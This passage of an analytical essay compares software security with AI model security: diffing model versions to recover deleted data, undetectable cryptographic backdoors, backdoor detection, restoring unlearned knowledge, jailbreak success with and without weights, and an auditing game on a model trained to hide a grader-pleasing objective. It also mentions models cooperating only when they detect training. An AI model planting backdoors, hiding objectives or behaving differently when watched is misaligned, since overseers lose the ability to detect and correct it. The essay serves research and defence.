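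An old copy reveals the most when the developer has deleted something. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025), Wu, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start without 10% of them. They then tried to reconstruct each deleted text from its first half by favoring words to which the old model gave a high probability and the new model a lower one.

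Suppose the old model gives one possible next word a probability of 40% and another 30%, while the new model gives them 40% and 5%. The old model alone would produce the first word, but the large drop for the second suggests that that word came from the deleted text.

On one dataset, the old version of a small model, Phi-1.5, reproduced 10.1% of the deleted passages exactly. Using the old and new versions together raised this to 22.4%. With Llama 2 7B, the figure rose only from 38.4% to 43.8%. The gain is smaller when the old model has memorized the text well. The new versions alone reproduced about 1% or less, so deletion worked against someone who had only the new version.

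An attacker may not need the old copy. Some developers make a model "forget" a subject by training it to refuse questions about it, and the refusals then reveal what the developer wanted to hide. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified all the people or things that models had supposedly forgotten and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, using only queries and the data that the developer had kept.

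Patch diffing endangers people who haven't updated, but they can protect themselves by installing the update. Comparing models can expose people named in deleted records, who can't protect themselves by installing an update. Patch diffing can also produce an input that exploits the old program wherever it still runs, whereas comparing models mostly recovers a subject, a pattern of behavior or a piece of text.

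Attackers can still use an old copy of a model to prepare attacks on the new one, but its value is uncertain. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that both attacks and defenses may transfer poorly between versions.

### Removing a flaw and reducing its risk

Musser and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of security and AI specialists, distinguish remediation, which removes a vulnerability, from mitigation, which reduces the risk while the vulnerability remains. They expected AI developers to rely more on mitigation, and to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online more often, because removing a vulnerability might be expensive or impossible.

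Declaring `len` as unsigned remediates the bug by changing one word of the source code. A programmer can see that the check will now reject every negative length and treat all other lengths as before. Zingg and colleagues observe that most security patches change only a few lines. Training a model to refuse a jailbreak, by contrast, changes weights that the model also uses for other requests. Nobody can tell from the changed weights which inputs they affect, so the developer has to test the model again. Musser and colleagues warn that the model may become worse at ordinary tasks.

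Zingg and colleagues argue that such light fixes are unreliable and sometimes only leave the flaw better hidden. Zhong and Raghunathan's results support this. One model they studied had undergone training to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, and they partly restored that knowledge by changing the model's activations. This only works on one's own copy of the model, but it shows that the knowledge was still there.

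Zingg and colleagues say that only retraining from scratch can guarantee that a flaw is gone. That is reasonable for a flaw that comes from particular training data, and Wu and colleagues' new models are some evidence for it. But it's too optimistic for jailbreaks, which usually have no identifiable set of examples that a developer could leave out. Zingg and colleagues also say that it may be impossible to make a model produce only safe outputs, even with safe training data.

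Fixes for open models are also hard to distribute. Operating systems and app stores deliver software updates automatically, but open models have no established equivalent. People run them offline, and many have fine-tuned their copies, so a new version might not work with their changes.

### What the host of a model can do

A company that runs a model on its own servers avoids the distribution problem. It can add a filter, suspend an account or replace the model, and the change applies to every user at once. The owner of a website has the same advantage when fixing a flaw on the server. Outsiders also can't subtract the model's old weights from the new ones.

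These measures are mostly mitigations. *Section 3*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, describes two that the company used to limit misuse for hacking. Classifiers monitored the model's activations for prohibited use, and only vetted partners had access. Neither measure removes the model's ability to write exploits. The summary doesn't show how well the classifiers worked, and classifiers can have flaws too.

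Mitigation can still make an attack much harder. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time will probably succeed within 100 attempts, but if the provider notices failed attempts and suspends the account after five, the chance of success falls to about 10%. Someone with ten accounts gets 50 attempts and a 64% chance, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the provider can stop people from opening new accounts.

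The claim that models cannot be patched is therefore mostly right about removing flaws, but it is still possible to protect users quickly. Developers who publish weights have far fewer options. Zingg and colleagues point out that these developers cannot enforce a filter on copies that other people run, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. They conclude that developers have to test an open model before release, assuming that attackers will alter it.

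## Deliberate concealment and proven limits on inspection

Computer scientists have proved that no method can determine for every program whether it has a flaw, and that for some neural networks doing so probably takes impractically long. Testers may therefore be unable to rule out flaws in a model by inspecting it before release. These proofs concern the hardest cases, which matter most when someone has deliberately hidden a flaw.

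### What no program analyzer can do

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever writes outside a buffer. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word `strcpy`, which a text search can check.

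No analyzer can always tell whether a program will ever write outside a buffer. If one could, someone could take any program that only does arithmetic and add a final line that writes outside a buffer. The new program would make the bad write only if the arithmetic finished, so the analyzer could determine whether the original program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in every case.

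Tools such as CodeQL raise false alarms and miss flaws, but they are still useful because they don't have to be right about every program. Programmers write code that their colleagues have to maintain, so they usually check a length shortly before using it and write loops that count up to a visible limit. An analyzer that handles these patterns will find real flaws, although someone could write a program that defeats it. Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup>, far too many to check one by one.

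### Checking a network

A standard network finishes after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking it. In a network of ReLU neurons, each neuron replaces a negative value with zero and leaves any other value unchanged. If a checker fixes which of these two cases applies to each neuron, the network becomes a set of weighted sums, and standard methods can quickly determine whether an input that fits that combination produces a forbidden output. Checking every combination always gives the right answer, but a large network has too many to check.

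Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who built the solver Reluplex, also proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a bad input once they have it, but finding one is as hard, in the worst case, as satisfying a long list of logical conditions. This is because ReLU neurons can do logic. If *x*, *y* and *z* are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y* − *z*)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can calculate this for every condition in a list and add up the results, using 1 − *x* for "not *x*". The total can reach the number of conditions only if all of them can be true at once. (The full proof also needs a way to keep the inputs at 0 or 1.) A fast checker for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such logic problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can.

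In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve these logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that this doesn't establish P = NP, which would mean that NP-complete problems have fast solutions. The result also doesn't help anyone check a network. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, and no computer could come close to storing an input that large.

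Practical verifiers approximate, as program analyzers do. They calculate a range certain to contain the network's output. Suppose *x* is between −1 and 1 and the network outputs max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). Each term is between 0 and 1, so a simple verifier calculates an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. The verifier can't prove that the output stays below 1.5, although it does.

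This imprecision accumulates from layer to layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff had to check even GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, one layer at a time. A typical check of one input at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

### Hidden code still has to run

Malware authors often pack their programs. The packed file contains an encrypted copy of the program and a short loader that decrypts the copy when the file runs. Static analysis finds only the loader and what looks like random data.

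Obfuscation leaves the instructions in place but makes them hard to follow. For example, an obfuscator may add code that runs only if *x*(*x* + 1) is odd. That never happens, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, but a tool that doesn't recognize this has to analyze the useless code. Some obfuscators translate a program into instructions for an invented processor and include an interpreter for them. The analyst must then work out what these instructions mean before reading the translated program.

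However, the processor eventually needs real instructions, so an analyst can run a packed program on an isolated machine, wait for the loader to finish and copy the decrypted program from memory. Recording the obfuscated program as it runs shows that it never takes the useless branch. The program's author can make such analysis harder, for example by having the program behave harmlessly when it detects a debugger.

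A recording of a program's execution also covers only the code that ran. An author can encrypt part of a program with a password that the file doesn't contain. Until someone enters the password, an analyst with the whole file can see that there is an encrypted part but can't read it.

A developer can also encrypt a network's weights on disk, but anyone who controls the machine running the network can read every weight and activation. To hide a change from that person, an attacker has to make the altered weights look like unaltered ones.

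### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker activates with a special input, called a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can keep a secret key and use it to work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

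"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a black-box construction that uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier otherwise behaves exactly as before.

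Even with all the weights, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights may still notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. This resembles the program with the encrypted part, where an analyst can see that part of the code is encrypted but can't decrypt it.

With their white-box construction, there is nothing to notice. It applies to a simple type of network that outputs the sign of

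*w*<sub>1</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>1</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + *w*<sub>m</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>m</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>m</sub>)).

An honest trainer chooses every *g* and *b* at random and trains only the output weights *w*. A dishonest trainer picks a secret *k*, then chooses each *g* so that it looks random but *g* · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a cycle, which reverses its sign because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. The total also changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

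If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can distinguish this network from one trained honestly, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks.

| Construction | Networks it covers | What has to be hard | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any classifier | Forging a signature | Any input that triggers the backdoor |
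| Cosine network | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices | Whether there is a backdoor at all |
| ReLU network | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Finding a faint pattern in random data (sparse PCA) | Whether there is a backdoor at all |

With the cosine backdoor, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*, and then use it on any other application. The signature checker doesn't have this weakness, because a valid signature on one message doesn't help anyone sign another.

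The bank may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. It can add random noise to each application several times and average the classifier's answers, which cancels the effect of small changes. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. Further training doesn't reliably disable the backdoor, because an attacker can build the signature checker so that training leaves it intact.

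### The lattice attacks of 2026

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. If someone knows only an awkward description of the grid, finding a point very close to the origin seems to be extremely hard. Many new encryption schemes use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the schemes faster.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a much faster quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured.

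The cosine backdoor relies on the problem being hard for arbitrary lattices, so the new algorithm doesn't seem to make it detectable. That is an inference, because CIRG doesn't discuss backdoors. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a title for Anthropic's paper that also mentions "integral lattices", so a specialist might still find a connection between the algorithm and the cosine backdoor. The signature backdoor is safer for the attacker because the attacker can use a signature scheme that has nothing to do with lattices.

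The algorithm is also far from practical on structured lattices. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of two US encryption standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only for structures much larger than those in use.

### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

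A defender who can't find a backdoor in the weights might still recognize the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and then alters the function to give a different answer for the trigger but the same answer for almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

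The defender can win if an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that type from examples. The defender runs the suspicious function on random inputs, almost none of which are affected by the change, and trains a copy on the outputs. If the copy and the function give different outputs for the input being tested, that input is probably the trigger. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the test reliable.

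For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only needs to count the questions an input passes through. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one in a million random inputs pass through 30 or more questions, because 1,000/2<sup>30</sup> is slightly less than one millionth. But a change that affects almost no inputs needs many questions to single them out, so a very long path is a warning sign. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses how the function reaches its answer.

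No efficient defense works for general logical circuits, assuming that standard cryptography is secure and that a strong form of obfuscation exists. This obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that no efficient method can tell which of two circuits with the same behavior was the original. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied assumptions. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, reverses its answer for the trigger and obfuscates the result, so the defender can do little better than guess.

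An attacker can sometimes defeat a simple monitor with much less effort. Christiano and colleagues describe two logical formulas that disagree on just one input. When the altered formula is given random inputs, each possible combination of values occurs at each operation at least one-eighth of the time, so a search for parts that are almost never active would find none.

All these constructions let the attacker choose the function or its random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only use labeled training examples to teach the model which inputs are triggers. This attacker can install only a rule that the model can learn through training, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

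Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both attacker and defender succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, but neither did better than chance with a similar rule designed to be hard to learn. The defender needs examples of triggers, perhaps from an earlier attack, so the result doesn't help someone who has no sign that a backdoor exists.

### Certifying an explanation

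Ladner and Althoff study what can be proved about explanations of a network that use interpretable replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders and similar substitutes for parts of a model. Researchers usually use only ordinary text to check that the replacement matches the model.

One experiment tested whether the same features stay active when a sentence is paraphrased. It compared the 20 most active features before and after, dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. If the lists share 10 features, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. The experiment covered nine replacement networks for five models and looked at the worst layer of each. Replacing one word with a synonym gave scores between 0.27 and 0.70. Having a language model rephrase the whole sentence gave scores between 0.05 and 0.38. A score of 0.05 means the two lists share only about two features.

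These scores probably make paraphrases look more disruptive than they are. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for several paraphrases, drew a box around them and used gradients to search the box for the point with the least overlap. There may be no sentence that produces those activations. In their main example, which replaces "someone" with "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample, the gradient search removed all four biological features from the top eight. The example doesn't show that the synonym alone would remove them. The model also predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word replacements, so some changes in the features may correctly reflect a change in the model.

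Their method calculates a limit δ for a box and proves that, at every point in the box, no output value of the replacement differs from the original's by more than δ. The true worst case lies between δ and the largest difference that gradient search can find. In GPT-2, both numbers rise in later layers, so the replacements there really are less faithful.

The same calculations can guarantee that a feature stays on the list of most active features. Suppose the list has two places, and the activations can vary within these ranges:

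| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4.5 |

Only B can reach A's lowest value, so A is certain to stay on the list. Both A and C can exceed B's lowest value, so B might drop out.

To certify an explanation of one layer, researchers therefore need a small δ and certainty that the features they rely on will stay on the list throughout the box. Neither condition is close to being met yet. For one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain. Retraining the replacement with the verifier in mind lowered δ by about 90%, but its median was still about 50. In a typical box, the paraphrases moved no activation by more than about 0.7 in either direction, so an error of 50 would be enormous.

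To certify a whole model, researchers would also have to show that the possible outputs of each block of layers fit inside the box they checked for the next block. Ladner and Althoff report that their boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at one layer. Even a perfectly faithful replacement might have no feature for the unsafe behavior an auditor is looking for.

### Opacity that nobody planned

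Programmers usually want others to understand their code, and obfuscators want to prevent it, but ordinary training lowers a model's error on the training data whether or not the result is readable. The proofs therefore don't show that an ordinary model is impossible to understand. A particular network can be easy to check even though checking ReLU networks in general is NP-complete, just as an analyzer can handle most ordinary code despite Rice's theorem. To find out how many neurons in real models are polysemantic, researchers have to study those models.

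The white-box backdoors also require a hidden layer that stays random. Ordinary training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic obfuscation, but they find it much more plausible that training would obfuscate a model in a looser sense. This concerns them because a model might learn to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. They hope that training records would help a defender. In their own construction, anyone with the attacker's original key can easily detect the trigger.

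The proofs matter more when a model comes from an untrusted supplier. An inspector who finds nothing may have missed a backdoor that no efficient inspection could find. Publishing the training data may not solve this. Zingg and colleagues note that a few poisoned documents are often enough to install a backdoor. Even if someone finds the documents, the developer can say they came from someone else.

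A buyer could instead demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the supplier can plant the cosine backdoor by changing only the random numbers used in training, so the proof must cover those too. Zingg and colleagues report that researchers have verified training for models with about a billion parameters, but the method is not yet efficient enough for the largest models.

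## How much access has been worth in practice

Proofs about the hardest cases don't show how much source code or weights help an ordinary attacker. This is hard to measure because attackers rarely explain how they found a flaw and nobody assigns them levels of access at random. For software, researchers have mostly compared open-source programs with programs released only as binaries.

### Attacks on 960 networks

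In 2010, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied what attackers do once a vulnerability is public. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reports that the study used 400 million alerts raised over two years by intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. These systems compare network traffic with patterns typical of known attacks, called signatures. Ransbotham matched the alerts with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and classified the affected programs by hand as open or closed source.

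Attacks on open-source flaws began about three days sooner than attacks on closed-source flaws, and their penetration rate, meaning how widely they spread, was roughly 50% higher. If attacks on a closed-source flaw eventually reached 10 of every 100 clients, attacks on a similar open-source flaw would have reached about 15. An alert records an attempted attack, so the figures don't measure how many attacks succeeded.

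Ransbotham did not conclude that open-source software is less secure, although the obvious explanation for the finding is that attackers read the source and worked out the exploit faster. Xakep (2010) lists several reasons not to draw that conclusion. Open-source projects may catch more flaws before release, which leaves attackers fewer to use. The flaws that remain may be shallower and less important. Open and closed programs also tend to serve different purposes, and some kinds of program are easier to attack whether or not anyone can read the code.

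Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, thought the data could not support the conclusion at all. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), he argued that a single widely exploited flaw in the blogging software WordPress could skew the study's results. He also pointed to how Microsoft releases fixes. Suppose a closed-source vendor and an open-source project each fix ten equally dangerous flaws. The vendor puts all ten fixes into one monthly update, so attackers need to exploit only one of the flaws to break into machines that lack the update. The project releases its fixes separately, and attackers write exploits for five of the flaws. The open-source flaws then look five times as likely to attract an attack, although access to the code made no difference.

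Bundling would better explain a difference in how many flaws attackers use than a lead of three days. The lead might come from the fixes, since an open-source fix can become public before users receive the update, as Barth and colleagues found with Firefox. In that case, the problem is publishing fixes too early, which a project can avoid without closing its code.

Ransbotham also found that attackers moved sooner and reached more clients when a signature for the flaw was available, and suggested that attackers learn to exploit a flaw by reverse engineering its signature. Part of this effect could be an artifact, because a detection system can't easily recognize an attack until it has a signature for it. The data also leave out attacks on unpublished flaws for the same reason, as Aitel objected. Source code might help most with those attacks, since the attacker has to find the flaw first.

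### Vulnerabilities in 17 programs

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) looked at an earlier stage, the publication and repair of vulnerabilities. It compared eight open-source packages with nine closed-source ones, mostly programs that do similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. The vulnerability data run to January 2009. The table gives the median for each group.

| Measure | Open source | Closed source |
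|---|---|---|
| Typical severity, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of vulnerabilities with a severity of 7 or more | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share still without a fix | 17.6% | 30.4% |

Schryen tested both differences in severity and found neither statistically significant. If the two groups were alike, differences this large would appear by chance about 11% of the time for typical severity and 6% for the share of severe flaws, both above the usual 5% cutoff. But a test on only 17 packages can easily miss a real difference, and all three medians favor open source. The results therefore fit a modest advantage for open source about as well as they fit no difference.

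New vulnerabilities appeared at a roughly constant rate in 12 of the 17 packages, six in each group, but the rates varied widely between packages. Firefox 2 had a new published vulnerability about every 5 days and Internet Explorer 7 about every 13 days, while the web servers Apache 2 and Microsoft's IIS 5 each had one about every 41 days. Schryen warns against treating these rates as security ratings, because people search harder in popular programs and large programs have more code to search.

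Differences between vendors, and even within one vendor, were larger than the difference between open and closed source. Microsoft had left 4% of the known vulnerabilities in Office 2003 unfixed, compared with 66% in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concludes that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the source is public. Smith (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, reached a similar view from up to a decade of data on popular open and closed programs. The study followed each version from release to its fourth disclosed vulnerability and found that factors outside the software played a much greater role than the software itself.

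Counts of published vulnerabilities can make an open-source project look worse than a closed program of the same quality, and studying more packages would not fix this. A closed-source vendor that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it without telling anyone, and the flaw then never enters the database. An open-source project can't hide a repair so easily. Jay Lyman, an analyst whom LinuxInsider interviewed about Ransbotham's study, asked how many flaws people had discovered in proprietary code and never reported.

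### Different outcomes

Ransbotham and Schryen can both be right, because exploitation and disclosure are different outcomes and Schryen did not study exploits. Suppose that an open and a closed program each have 50 published vulnerabilities a year, equally severe and equally often repaired. Attackers exploit the open program's flaws after four days on average and the closed program's after seven. Schryen's measures would be identical for the two programs, while Ransbotham's would show that attackers exploited the open program's flaws three days sooner on average.

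Openness can also help attackers and defenders at the same time. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, start from a simple model in which a program has *e* exploitable errors and each of *a* attackers makes one attempt to find one. If an attempt finds any particular error with probability *p*, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is

1 − (1 − *ep*)<sup>*a*</sup>.

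With three errors, ten attackers and a *p* of 1%, the attackers have a 26% chance. If they lack the source code and *p* falls to 0.1%, their chance falls to 3%.

The defenders have a harder task because they must find every error, while the attackers need only one. Suppose there are three errors and 100 defenders, each with a 1% chance of finding any particular error. Together, the defenders have a 63% chance of finding a given error, but only about a 25% chance of finding all three. Doubling the number of defenders raises these chances to about 87% and 65%. For any one error, each extra defender helps less than the one before, because someone else is more likely to have found it already. Härtig and colleagues extend the model to a race between the two sides, in which the defenders' chance of winning cannot rise above a certain limit, however many defenders there are.

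This is a reason to doubt that many readers will make open code safe. The model doesn't measure how much access is worth, because that depends on how far *p* falls without the source, which is an assumed input. The model also leaves out people who test closed programs from the outside and report what they find, so it probably underestimates the defenders of closed software.

### The F5 theft

When someone steals source code, the same program goes from closed to open for one group of attackers. Thefts therefore look like a better test than comparing two different programs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. The largest recent theft was from F5, whose BIG-IP products manage traffic and access for large organizations.

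In October 2025, F5 disclosed that state-backed hackers had gained long-term access to its development systems and copied some of BIG-IP's source code. The Record's *CISA warns of ‘significant’ threat to federal networks* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to update their F5 products within a week or so. CISA warned that the source code could give the hackers "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software", since they could use static and dynamic analysis to look for unknown flaws. F5 said at the time that it knew of no attacks on undisclosed flaws.

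The hackers also took information about vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on. A description of an unrepaired flaw may be more useful to an attacker than the source code, because the attacker doesn't have to search for the flaw. Anything the hackers did later could have come from either the source code or the vulnerability information.

The first known exploitation came to light in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of BIG-IP that controls users' access. F5 had disclosed the flaw and released a fix on the day it confirmed the theft, saying that attackers could use the flaw only to disrupt the system. It later learned that attackers were using it to run their own code, and raised its severity to 9.8 out of 10. F5 had underestimated the flaw for five months despite having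 the complete source.

Several accounts connect these attacks with the theft. The Stack mentions the two together without saying that one led to the other. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* says that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data", but offers no evidence. *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in F5 BIG-IP Access Policy Manager*, a government alert from CSA Singapore, refers only to a threat actor.

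Attackers could have exploited this flaw without the stolen files, because the fix had been available since October and anyone with the old and new versions could compare them. Nobody has said publicly when the attacks began. BIG-IP was already a regular target. According to The Record, the security company Mandiant reported in 2024 that contractors for China's Ministry of State Security were exploiting an earlier BIG-IP flaw. Investigators later linked the theft to China too, but that doesn't show that the thieves carried out the 2026 attacks or used the stolen source code in them.

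A flaw exploited before a fix exists would be a better candidate, because attackers can't have learned of it from the update. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports one such flaw from September 2026, a buffer overflow in the same part of BIG-IP that attackers were using to run code without logging in. Neither F5's record of the flaw nor CISA's names the attackers or their targets. Someone could find a buffer overflow by reading stolen source or by fuzzing the binary. So far, there is no public proof that any attack came from the stolen source.

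### The Windows leak

An older case connects source and flaw more directly. In February 2004, parts of the Windows 2000 and Windows NT source code appeared on file-sharing networks. Softpanorama notes that only a small portion leaked, but many security experts predicted new and better attacks. Within days, someone published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5 and said they had found it by reading the leaked code. The browser stored a length from an image file as a signed number, so a very large value became negative and passed the check, just as −1 does in the textbook example with `len`.

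In this case, source code evidently helped someone find a flaw. But Microsoft said it had already found the flaw and fixed it in a newer version of the browser, so the leak mainly endangered people who had not upgraded. By Schryen's count, people published a vulnerability in Windows 2000 about every nine days between 2000 and early 2009, at a roughly constant rate. A large and lasting increase after the leak would probably show up in those data, but a smaller one might not.

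It's impossible to tell how much access to the Windows or F5 source helped without knowing how many flaws the same people would have found in the same time with only the binary. Comparing flaw counts before and after a theft doesn't settle this, because the victim's response can also change the count. F5 hired outside firms to review its code, and such reviews can reveal flaws that have nothing to do with the thieves. An absence of reported attacks also proves little, since a spy agency that finds a flaw in stolen source has strong reasons to use it rarely and keep it secret.

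Laboratory experiments can properly measure the value of source code by testing the same program with and without it. The loss depends on the method. Fuzzers cover only slightly less code without the source, while the static analysis tools that Mantovani and colleagues tested lost a third of their detections. However, these experiments measure individual tools, and a determined attacker can switch to whichever tool is least affected.

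### An auditing game

Researchers can test the value of access more directly on neural networks, because they can give one person a model's weights and let another only send it inputs. Anthropic did this on a small scale in 2025, in what it called an auditing game. It trained a language model to have a hidden objective of pleasing the automated graders used in training, even where they rewarded the wrong thing. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

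This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only one team lacked the weights. If access made no difference, and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway because it was less skilled or less lucky, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. No other outcome with these teams could have been less likely under that assumption, so the game could not have given strong statistical evidence.

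The game also varied access to the weights and the training data together. The data included documents describing the graders' mistakes, so a team could learn much of the answer by searching text, without examining the weights. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the behavior. No team had the weights without the data, or the data with only API access, so the game didn't show which kind of access mattered more.

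Minder and colleagues' later experiment on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models is larger and avoids this problem, because the AI agents that investigated the models never saw the training data. The agent given activation differences identified the purpose of the training more than twice as often as the best agent without them, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the successful agent could compare the model with a version from before the training, which an ordinary auditor with only the model's weights couldn't do. The models also carried unusually strong traces of their training. In the auditing game, the teams were looking for an objective that the model had learned to pursue in many situations, which is closer to what a safety auditor fears. Together, the two experiments make it likely that internal access helps auditors, but they don't show how much it would help with a new model that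 nobody had deliberately altered.

### Attacks on models with and without weights

The evidence on how much access helps attackers comes from many studies that used different models, requests and judges. Zingg and colleagues, who reviewed it in October 2026, report that attacks using the weights are highly effective and can beat the best black-box attacks, but that black-box attacks already succeed in many cases. One paper they cite reports jailbreaking black-box models in twenty queries. They conclude that more openness probably raises the success rate of jailbreaks or lowers their cost.

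If black-box attacks already succeed on 95% of requests, access to the weights can raise the success rate by at most five percentage points, although it may save an attacker a great deal of time. If black-box attacks succeed on only 5%, access could raise the rate far more. Studies on poorly defended models will therefore tend to find that access to the weights hardly affects success, but that may not hold for models that are harder to break. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights of those models are not public, so outsiders can't test how much the weights would help an attacker.

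Black-box attackers often have another model's weights. They can develop an input on an open model and send it to a closed one. Zingg and colleagues infer from this that publishing one model may reduce the safety of others. Such attacks also make the value of the target's own weights harder to estimate, because the fair comparison is with an attacker who already has a similar model's weights. The gain over that attacker should be smaller than the gain over one with no weights.

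Access to the training data and the rest of the training process can also help an attacker. A model may have learned a less common language well enough to answer requests in it, but not well enough to recognize harmful ones. Someone with the training data could see which languages are rare in the text used to train the model to refuse. An attacker could also find these languages by trial and error, because there are few enough to try, so the data would mostly save effort. Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that access to a model's guardrails, such as its filters, also raises attackers' success rates.

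In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text, such as a medical record, was in a model's training data. Zingg and colleagues find that attacks with the weights are only marginally stronger than attacks without them. This is probably because the main clue, an unusually high probability for the text's exact wording, is in the model's output, so the weights add little if the attacker's API returns such probabilities. These attacks are weak against general-purpose models and stronger against models fine-tuned on a smaller collection. Researchers have also extracted passages of training data from closed models using only queries.

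Defenders don't always gain from the weights either. They can check a model for poisoning with detectors that examine its weights or with detectors that only query it. According to Zingg and colleagues, both kinds have worked, but both often fail when the poisoned behavior has no trigger. They conclude that open weights and data currently give no meaningful help in detecting poisoned models.

Skill can matter more than access. Without access to Grok 4.5's weights, FAR.AI found that expert guidance made combinations of techniques about twelve times as likely to be universal jailbreaks. When Xiao and colleagues tested exploits built from patches, the choice of model also seemed to matter more than whether the model had source code or only binaries.
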